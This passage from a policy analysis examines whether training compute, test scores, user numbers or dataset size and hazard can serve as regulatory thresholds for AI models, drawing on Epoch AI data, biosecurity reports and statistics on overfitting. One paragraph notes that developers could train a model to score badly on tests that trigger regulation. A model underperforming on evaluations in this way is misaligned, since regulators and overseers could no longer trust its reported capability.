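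Ruan and colleagues dropped that assumption. They collected 77 openly available models from 21 families, all before any fine-tuning, and compared their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. A single general score, calculated as a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. They then compared this score with compute:

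S = θ × log C + ν

S is the general score. The slope θ is the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute (if the logarithm is to base ten), and ν sets the starting level. Both can differ between families. Within a family, the line fitted very well, accounting for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9).

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks for any one family, because a family often has only three to five models. Three random points give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. The same pattern across many families is much harder to attribute to chance.

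A single compute threshold can capture different model families at different levels of ability, even when compute predicts ability almost perfectly within each family. Suppose two families both gain ten points from each tenfold increase in compute, but one scores five points higher at any given amount of compute. That family needs only about a third as much compute to reach the same score, and its models would score five points higher than the other family's at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

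Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, on tasks that require a series of actions, using agent-task results only from weaker models. This was a stronger test than fitting a line to known results. But they based the prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, partly because OpenAI hadn't published its compute. The result is therefore better evidence for benchmark scores as a measure of capability than for compute.

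Epoch AI's more recent *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A model at the EU threshold and one at the American threshold would therefore differ by about 12 points on average. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the increase is about 17 points, but individual models are scattered much more widely around the trend.

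These slopes leave out OpenAI's o1 and many of the other best models because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The same gap affects its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In a reply to a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI pointed out that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Comparisons of the index with compute therefore mainly cover models that regulators worry about less.

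According to Epoch AI, general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about a factor of four per year since 2010, so a model released three years after another might have 64 times the compute and would also benefit from three years of better data and methods. A regression that leaves out release date attributes all of the improvement to compute, but part of it comes from other factors, since DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all beat older models trained with the same compute.

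A regulator can't use any of these slopes to work out how far off a prediction for a new model would be. The closest figure comes from Epoch AI's test of estimating compute from scores, where the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is reasonably accurate for models whose developers publish their compute, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for models built with newer methods by developers who don't.

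### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

While GPT-4 was still a current model, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds, arguing that frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". OpenAI's 2025 releases broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

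The reason was post-training, which is all the training done after the main run, or pre-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training, which produced the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

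In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the developer could match that model by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't use the new techniques on GPT-4.5 itself because this would have taken too long and needed too many experiments, at a time when Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. This explanation is informed guesswork, since Epoch AI had no inside account of the decision.

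The amount of compute used to train GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For a later cost estimate, Epoch AI worked from the hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 50% utilisation, that range gives about 1.5 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run, utilisation would have to be as low as about 21% to match the listed figure. GPT-4.5 could therefore be on either side of the American threshold.

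A model that matched GPT-4.5 with a tenth of its compute might fall above or below the EU threshold. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the more efficient model would have used 6.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, as the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes, the more efficient model would have used about 2 × 10^25, which is above it.

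The same post makes a good case that adding compute was still improving models as much as expected. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from one billion to 405 billion parameters. Since Meta's methods had little time to improve, the differences between the models mostly reflect scale. The post uses them to estimate the improvement from ten times the compute, and finds that GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was at least as large as expected. GPT-4.5 was a normal result of using more compute, but another method overtook it.

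Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold per year. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best competing models. Ranking models by training compute would have been a poor way to identify the best ones during this period.

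Capability, meanwhile, has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared. As of September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had increased by 14 points per year since then, compared with six points per year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar change on three of the four measures it examined. Epoch AI couldn't determine how much of the change came from reasoning itself, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting models use more compute when answering.

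The mismatch between compute and capability may be temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training and have to increase their whole compute budget again. If so, compute would go back to being a better guide to which models are strongest, though it would still be a poor one when methods change fastest.

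### Is the relation too unstable for law?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, had argued a year earlier that regulators should expect this kind of change. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that the thresholds in force were likely to fail, because better data and techniques outside the main training run were improving models without much extra compute. She also argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so legislators had no good way to choose a threshold.

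Her best-known evidence is that some small models beat large ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B (8 billion) beats BLOOM (176 billion). On a public leaderboard of open models, the number of large models that scored below the best small one increased over time.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon has 22.5 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but the two would have used the same compute if Meta had trained its model on 22.5 times as many tokens as Falcon's. The examples are therefore strong evidence against a parameter threshold and weaker evidence against a compute threshold. GPT-5 is a better example for Hooker's case than any she had in 2024, because that comparison is between amounts of compute.

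Her claim about prediction is also open to dispute. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth curves, which they could predict from small models. But they predicted results on known tests, while a legislator would need to predict abilities for which no good test exists yet.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", citing Hooker, but consider it acceptable as a first filter. They propose that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

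Both sides use analogies from other fields, and the choice of analogy accounts for much of the disagreement. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer that ran Hooker's lab, compares compute thresholds with the weight below which doctors consider a newborn at risk. Decades of evidence connect low birth weight with harm, and compute has nothing similar. Heim and Koessler compare them with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking the concentration of a contaminant before deciding whether to do a full risk assessment. A screening test can be much cruder than a diagnosis. (Cohere would have to comply with such rules, so it has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.)

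The reply works well for false alarms but badly for misses. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer runs some tests and shows that it is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Hooker's objection is mostly about misses, since she is concerned that small models are becoming more capable. The European Commission can individually designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but only after somebody notices it.

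Heim and Koessler's expectations about post-training have also only partly held up. They estimated that post-training gives the same gain as five to 20 times more compute, and suggested that regulators could allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning techniques is within that range, but those techniques alone would use up the whole buffer. Heim and Koessler also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. GPT-5 didn't skip several generations, but it did overtake a model with more compute, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order.

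Compute used after training has since become part of the problem. Ansari (2026) cites Hooker's objection and notes that a model can become more capable when its operator lets it reason for longer or generate many answers and pick the best. These methods don't change the model's training compute, so they can't move it across a training-compute threshold.

### Test scores and reach

If compute matters only because it predicts test scores, a law could use the scores themselves, which would have put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5. The choice of test would matter, but different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks' rankings of the same models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and rankings from benchmarks that cover many years are correlated partly because a 2025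 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test.

A general score can still hide the ability that matters. In Ruan and colleagues' data, programming ability formed a component separate from the general score, and it drove performance on agent tasks. A model built mainly for hacking could have a mediocre average score and still be among the most dangerous models for cyberattacks. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would do better with a cybersecurity test than with a general index.

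Developers also have more control over scores than over compute. They can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on the ones that count. Small changes in how a question is worded can alter the results, and a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. These problems matter more when a low score brings a legal benefit. Developers normally want strong results for marketing, but under the EU rules, a developer that wants to escape the systemic-risk class has a reason to submit weak ones.

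The number of users measures a model's reach and has little to do with its capability. A mediocre model that 100 million people rely on for medical advice could do more damage than a brilliant one with 1,000 users. Legislators already set thresholds based on reach. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it.

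Reach is a poor guide to dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model, and to misuse that needs only one capable attacker. It is also hard to count the users of a model that anyone can download and run privately. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest pairing reach with compute, so that a rule covers the most widely used models as well as the largest. They also suggest pairing capability tests with compute, to make sure the rule covers the most capable models.

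*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, treats compute and user numbers as threshold measures for different policy goals. It recommends that legislators first decide what a threshold should achieve, and that they let the measure be changed as well as the number. An agency that can only raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 operations can't fix the rule if the most capable models are no longer the ones that used the most compute.

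## Can a dataset measure do better than compute?

Training data is a natural candidate if legislators want to replace compute as the measure. A model that never saw any chemistry during training won't be much good at it, however many chips its developer used. Legislators could base a rule on a dataset's size, usually measured in tokens, or on its type, such as English prose or protein sequences. They could also base it on the quality of the content (how much a model learns from each token) or its hazard (whether a model could learn something dangerous). A short table of the mutations that help a virus spread could worry a regulator more than all of Wikipedia.

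Annex XIII of the EU AI Act includes the quality or size of the dataset among the criteria the Commission weighs when it considers designating a particular model. Recital 111 also mentions it, alongside criteria such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Neither passage gives a number of tokens or a way to measure quality. Officials can still use a vague criterion by weighing it against the others, but a threshold needs a number and a rule for counting.

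### Tokens compared with compute

Dataset size and compute agree as long as developers increase parameters and tokens in step. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest prediction error from roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. If P = D / 20, the usual formula for compute, 6 × P × D, becomes:

C ≈ 0.3 × D²

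At 10^25 FLOP, D is about 5.8 trillion tokens, for a model with about 290 billion parameters. At 10^26 FLOP, D is about 18 trillion tokens. If every developer kept to this ratio of tokens to parameters, a threshold of 5.8 trillion tokens would cover the same models as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and legislators could pick whichever was easier to count.

Many developers don't keep to the ratio. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use will often train one on far more data than the ratio suggests. The table uses parameter and token counts published by Meta, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The compute figures come from the formula and count only the parameters each model uses per token.

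| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

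All four models were trained on well over 5.8 trillion tokens, but only Llama 3.1 405B used more than 10^25 FLOP. The first three models' datasets differ in size by 4%, while their compute differs by a factor of more than 50.

The two Llama models are the fairest comparison, since the same company built them three months apart. The larger one is much more capable, but their token counts are too similar to distinguish them. Compute is a less reliable guide when newer models are included. Kimi K2 and GLM-5 are generally stronger than Llama 3.1 405B despite using much less compute, because methods had improved. A threshold of 20 trillion tokens would flag GLM-5 but not Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K2, so it would still miss one of the two stronger models.

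Switching to tokens alone would mostly discard information about model size. That might still be worthwhile if developers disclosed token counts more readily than compute, but they don't disclose either very precisely. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, in which they give the amount of text in broad bands. Google puts Gemini 3 Pro in the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, as Meta does Muse Spark. Every model in the table would also belong in that band.

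Dataset quality would be more useful than size if anyone could measure it. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, used about as much compute as Llama 3 8B and only about 10 trillion tokens, but it is far better at mathematics and science questions. Microsoft attributes this largely to carefully selected and machine-written training material. A regulator could compare two datasets by training the same small model on each and testing the results, but the ranking would depend on the test, a problem that effective compute shares.

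### A threshold for biological models

Data type was tried briefly as a criterion in President Biden's executive order, which set a 10^23 threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Sequence data is the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. Some models learn from these strings much as a chatbot learns from text, and can then propose new proteins.

There is a good argument for treating biological AI models separately. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which surveys 1,196 models released since about September 2024, concludes that data availability and quality limit progress in biology more than compute does. The largest training runs for specifically biological models had reached only about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the size of frontier runs, so a threshold meant for chatbots would miss all of these models.

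When the order was new, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* looked at nearly a hundred biological models and found one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that clearly exceeded 10^23 operations. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives an estimated 6 × 10^23 operations. Its developers trained it on 768 Nvidia A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At top speed, those chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. Either they averaged only 18% of top speed or the estimate is too low, but the model exceeds the threshold in both cases.

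But the developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, and they had described the model before the order existed. They probably never had to report anything to the US government. So the biological threshold, like the general one, may have applied to nobody on the day it took effect.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that compute for biological models was growing by a factor of eight to ten per year, and at that rate many developers would soon have crossed it. But Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that scaling was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* puts recent growth at a factor of two to four per year. The American company EvolutionaryScale did cross the threshold while the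 order was in force. It announced its largest ESM3 model in June 2024 and reported slightly more than 10^24 FLOP.

Most biological models are too small to come close to 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion known protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens if an average protein has 200 amino acids (its building blocks) and each counts as one token. A model trained once on every known protein would need about 12 billion parameters to reach 10^23 FLOP. Most of the models in Epoch AI's later survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with three billion parameters would have to train on every known protein four times to reach the same total.

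Whether that makes the threshold a failure depends on whether the small models are dangerous. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) listed the ineffectiveness of compute restrictions on such models among four main challenges for regulators. The best evidence came later, when RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated a shortlist of 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received the highest rating, "Red", and another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the tools in the top group are open source, and that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and public data.

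These ratings are expert judgments, and there seems to be no published comparison of the 13 "Red" tools' compute with the 10^23 threshold. The threshold would miss nearly all 13 if they are typical of the field, but leading tools may well be larger than average.

Even among protein models, the same amount of compute can indicate different levels of capability. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which generate sequences, use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. A threshold low enough to cover the top specialised models would therefore also cover many mediocre protein language models.

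### How much biology is "primarily"?

The order didn't define "primarily". The most natural reading is that more than half of the training data has to be biological, and Epoch AI found that this leaves a large gap. The language model Galactica-120B used more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included major protein and gene databases. It would probably have escaped the biological rule because those databases were a minority of the data, which was mostly text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might use around ten trillion tokens. Even if its developer included all 1.4 trillion tokens of known protein data, the dataset would be only 14% biological.

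Epoch AI suggests that such a model might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biology. That is plausible, but Epoch AI doesn't test it. Training on text might help a model interpret what its user wants from a protein, or it might just use up capacity.

A developer could also dilute a dataset on purpose. Someone with a trillion protein tokens could bring the protein share below half by adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training a model of the same size would then take roughly twice the compute. Few developers would spend millions of dollars to avoid writing a report, but they would be more tempted if the rule required a licence or banned the model.

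A dataset's biological share also depends on the unit used to count it. Three letters of DNA encode one amino acid, so proteins take three times as many tokens if a developer writes them as DNA, with one token per letter, instead of as amino acids. A dataset with half a trillion tokens of protein and a trillion tokens of text is 33% biological. Writing the same proteins as DNA would take 1.5 trillion tokens and raise the biological share to 60%.

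Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether a dataset measure should count all of a model's training data or only the data from its final stage. In Epoch AI's later survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adaptations of an existing model. Developers made an earlier example, Llama-molinst-protein-7b, by training Meta's general language model on instructions about proteins. Almost none of its total training data was biological, although the data in its final stage was.

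"Sequence data" is also a narrow term. The survey found that designing small molecules, such as drugs, was one of the two largest categories, and those models usually learn from databases of chemicals. Zakaria warns more generally that fixed categories miss risks that come from combining technologies, such as connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan experiments. The general-purpose model would not be primarily biological, and the tool might be far too small to reach 10^23.

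Legislators could avoid dilution by setting the threshold as an absolute amount of biological data instead of a share of the training data. Galactica would then be covered, and adding text would make no difference. But the rule would also cover any general model whose developer had included a large public protein database, perhaps without much thought.

### What counts as one dataset?

Any rule based on the amount of data has to deal with duplicates. Protein databases contain entries copied from one another, so Epoch AI couldn't simply add up their sizes. The collections that went into one database, BFD, now total about 4.1 billion sequences, but BFD has only 2.5 billion entries, presumably because its makers merged identical or nearly identical sequences. Developers often go further and group similar proteins before training, and they decide how similar the proteins in a group must be.

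Repeated passes over the same data also make dataset size ambiguous. The trillion tokens reported for xTrimoPGLM-100B count a protein again each time the model processed it. Its developers drew on 1.1 billion sequences from environmental samples and at most a few hundred million from another database. At 200 tokens per sequence, that is roughly 0.3 trillion distinct tokens, so the model went through its data at least about three times. A developer could honestly report either the total, which is the correct number for calculating compute, or the distinct count, which better describes what the model had available to learn.

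Synthetic data makes size even less meaningful. Laboratories have worked out the structures of about 213,000 proteins by experiment, at great expense. Two databases of structures predicted by AI models hold 986 million between them, over 4,600 times as many. A developer who added these would have a vastly larger dataset without one new measurement in it. (Under the EU's compute rule, the operations used to generate synthetic data count towards the model's total.)

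Filtering has the opposite effect, since a small change in size can matter a great deal. Only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, and of the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data as a safety measure. If a developer removed every viral entry from UniProtKB, the dataset would shrink by about 2% and remain entirely biological, so a threshold based on the size or type of data would treat models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions alike.

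Information about training data is easier to find than information about compute, at least in biology. Epoch AI found information about training datasets for 1,009 of the 1,196 models in its survey, but compute estimates for only a small subset. Biologists usually name the databases they use, and 46% of the models come with their training data. A rule based on which databases a developer used would be much easier to check than one based on how many operations its chips performed. However, the survey relies on published papers and covers little of what drug companies build in-house.

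### Controlling data by hazard

Some researchers would stop using size as the measure and look for the particular data that makes a model dangerous. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed starting with two groups of models: very large models (for example, above 10^26 operations) trained on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that isn't widely accessible. Under the second criterion, a small model could need oversight because of its training data.

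*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, treated new data as an early warning of worrying AI abilities. Models can't learn some of these abilities because the training data doesn't exist, so a new dataset linking genetic sequences to a pathogen's virulence or transmissibility would deserve attention before anyone had trained a model on it. In 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most data would stay open, and controls would tighten for the small portion that could teach a model how to make pathogens more dangerous.

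A hazard rule requires someone to decide which data belongs at which level, and this is hard. In Epoch AI's survey, 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A rule triggered by GISAID would flag fewer than 4% of the models with known datasets, a manageable number, but they would include work on vaccines and outbreak tracking. A rule triggered by any viral sequence would flag anyone who used UniProt, including people designing enzymes for laundry detergent.

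Controls on data also work better before a model's parameters are public. Epoch AI notes that if a developer leaves out dangerous sequences but releases the parameters, someone else can train the model further on the missing data and recover the ability. A rule based only on the original dataset would classify the model as safe, so the dangerous data would need protection too.

The US government has so far put its controls elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Congress has passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI in biology. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including building biological models, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain countries. The White House's November policy requires federally funded researchers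 to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. One Senate bill would set standards for biological datasets, but it aims to make them ready for use in AI.

The case for hazard thresholds depends on whether biological models need new data on dangerous pathogens to develop certain harmful abilities, which GovAI says is unclear. If they do, a small number of laboratories produce the data that matters, and controlling it could work better than any compute threshold. If public databases are enough, developers have had the dangerous data for years, and a rule about new datasets would miss the models they build with it.

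## Why does trying many measures mislead?

A threshold could use compute, parameters, tokens, cost, test scores, user numbers or hazardous data, and most of these come in several versions. A legislator might ask an analyst to try every one on past models and keep whichever best separates the models that needed oversight from the rest. With very few cases, the analyst will probably find a measure that fits the past perfectly but has nothing to do with danger. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the resulting rule fails on new models because it matches coincidences in the old ones.

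### Six generations and twenty measures

Suppose there have been six model generations, and experts agree that three of them needed oversight. An irrelevant measure, such as the number of words in the developer's announcement, ranks the six in a random order. There are 20 equally likely sets of three that could rank highest, so the measure has a 1/20 chance of ranking the three that needed oversight above the other three.

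If the analyst tries 20 irrelevant measures that are also unrelated to each other, each has a 1/20 chance of looking perfect. The chance that none of them does is (19/20)^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

The analyst might also accept a measure that ranks the three dangerous generations lowest. That doubles each measure's chance to 1/10, and the probability that at least one looks perfect rises to 88%. The analyst can usually think of a reason for either direction. For example, a long announcement might mean that the model can do more, and a short one might mean that the developer is hiding something.

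These figures assume the analyst requires a perfect fit. If five out of six is good enough, and the analyst can choose whichever threshold fits best, an irrelevant measure qualifies 30% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 20 measures qualifies would then be 99.9%.

A chance fit is also more likely when there are fewer dangerous cases. If only one of the six generations was dangerous, an irrelevant measure ranks it first with probability 1/6, and at least one of 20 such measures does so with probability 97%. More generations make a chance fit much less likely. If six of 12 generations were dangerous, an irrelevant measure ranks those six above the rest with probability 1/924, and at least one of 20 does so with probability of about 2%.

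### Hidden searches

Even an analyst who tests a single measure has to decide which models to include, where to put the threshold and which models to count as dangerous. Each decision has several defensible answers, and trying out different answers is similar to testing many measures.

The European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models shows how much a threshold can depend on which models are considered. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after dropping the small research models from its examples. Someone who preferred 10^22 could reasonably have argued for keeping those models.

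The definition of danger is even more flexible. An analyst might decide whether precautionary cases, such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, count as dangerous only after seeing which choice gives a cleaner result.

Seven measures, five threshold values, two lists of models and two definitions of danger make 140 possible analyses. An analyst may run only three or four of them and sincerely believe they did not search. But if each decision depended on the previous result, the other analyses still matter, because different data would have led the analyst to one of them.

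A search can also be spread over many people. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes a scam in which someone sends a free stock market newsletter that tells half the recipients the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next issue goes only to those who received the correct forecast, again split in half. If the scammer starts with 64 people, one will have seen six correct forecasts after six weeks. Similarly, if many researchers each propose a measure and people remember only the one that fits, its record looks much better than it should.

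### "Optimal" cutpoints in medicine

Cancer researchers have been making this mistake for decades. They often measure a substance in a tumour, called a marker, and ask whether patients with high levels of it do worse. To separate high from low, many tried every possible threshold, or cutpoint, and kept the one with the smallest P-value. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large between the two groups if the marker had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05, so a marker with no effect should appear significant only 5% of the time.

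*Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) showed that the search breaks this standard. A later letter, *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998), summarised the findings. With the search, an irrelevant marker passes about 40% of the time, and a P-value found this way must be about 0.002 to be as convincing as an ordinary 0.05.

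A study may try dozens of cutpoints, but neighbouring ones put nearly all the same patients in the same groups. The tests therefore mostly repeat each other, which is why the rate isn't higher. About ten unrelated tests would give the same 40%.

Altman skimmed a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three studies that had used the method or probably had. One reported P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers in breast cancer, which rose to 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. Another reported a P-value below 0.001 for a marker in melanoma, which was still significant after correction, at below 0.025. A result found by searching can be true, but its uncorrected P-value is a poor guide to whether it is.

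In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher demonstrated the problem with data from 109 breast cancer patients. They shuffled the marker values among the patients, which destroyed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutpoint. They did this 100 times and got 44 significant results. A formula that corrects for the search reduced this to five, the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. For the unshuffled data, the correction raised the P-value from 0.007 to 0.123.

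The search also exaggerated the size of the effect. In the real data, patients above the chosen cutpoint seemed to have 2.4 times the risk of the others. Once Holländer and colleagues allowed for the search, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.74 to 6.0, so the marker might have made no difference.

The best cutpoints for a marker can suggest opposite effects in different groups of patients. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* searched for cutpoints in three groups of brain tumour patients. High levels of the marker seemed harmful in one group, where the P-value rose from 0.0041 to 0.094 after correction, and protective in another. The cutpoints ranged from the 25th to the 67th percentile.

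A search for a threshold will find one even if none exists. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%, and testing many thresholds still produced an "optimal" one. The danger from AI models may also rise gradually with compute. If so, an analyst can still calculate the amount of compute that best separates past models, even though the danger doesn't jump at that amount.

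The medical studies had about 100 patients or more and usually searched over cutpoints for one marker at a time. Someone choosing an AI threshold has data from a few model generations and can search over measures as well as cutpoints.

### How wrong the winner can be

A standard formula gives a limit on how far a search can mislead. Call each combination of a measure and a threshold value a rule. A rule has an observed error rate, which is the share of past cases it gets wrong, and a true error rate, which is the share it would get wrong over all cases of the same kind. For a single rule chosen in advance and tested on n independent cases, the probability that the two rates differ by more than e is at most:

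2 × exp(−2 × n × e²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality. If the analyst tries M rules, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than e is at most M times as large, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be more than the sum of their separate chances. This step is the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni inequality. Setting the total equal to d, the risk that the analyst is willing to accept, and solving for e gives:

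error = √(ln(2M / d) / (2n))

The table uses d = 0.05, so the limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Independent cases (n) | Rules tried (M) | Possible gap between observed and true error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 184 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 334 | 20 | 0.10 |

If the best of 20 measures, each with one preset threshold, sorts all six generations correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 75%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. An analyst who tries 20 measures needs about 334 independent cases to reduce the possible gap between the observed and true error rates to 0.1. Trying five thresholds for each measure makes 100 rules, which is the case in the third row.

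The formula covers the worst case, and the limit is somewhat tighter for a rule that gets all six cases right. A rule with a true error rate of p does so with probability (1 − p)^6. Multiplying this by 20 and setting the result to 0.05 gives p = 0.63, which is lower than 0.75 but still too high to be useful to a regulator.

The number of cases matters much more than the number of rules. Trying 20 rules instead of one raises the number of cases needed from 184 to 334, which is less than double. Choosing one rule in advance is worthwhile, but with six cases it only reduces the possible gap from 0.75 to 0.55, which still leaves the analyst knowing very little.

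All of this assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as the models that the threshold will apply to. Model generations satisfy neither condition. Developers build each generation on the last, and future models will use methods that past ones didn't. The 33 models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP may be worth only about nine independent cases, if models from the same developer are closely alike. (The rules don't have to be independent for the union bound to hold. The 64% figure, by contrast, does depend on the 20 measures being unrelated.)

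### Measures that rise together

The measures people propose are closely related. Heim and Koessler point out that training data, parameters and compute have all grown together. Training costs have risen too, so all four measures are also correlated with the date.

The table gives invented figures for seven generations. In the first six, parameters and tokens double each year, so compute grows fourfold.

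| Generation | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Needed oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 billion | 0.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| 2 | 2 | 20 billion | 0.4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| 3 | 3 | 40 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
| 4 | 4 | 80 billion | 1.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
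| 6 | 6 | 320 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 7 (new method) | 7 | 15 billion | 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

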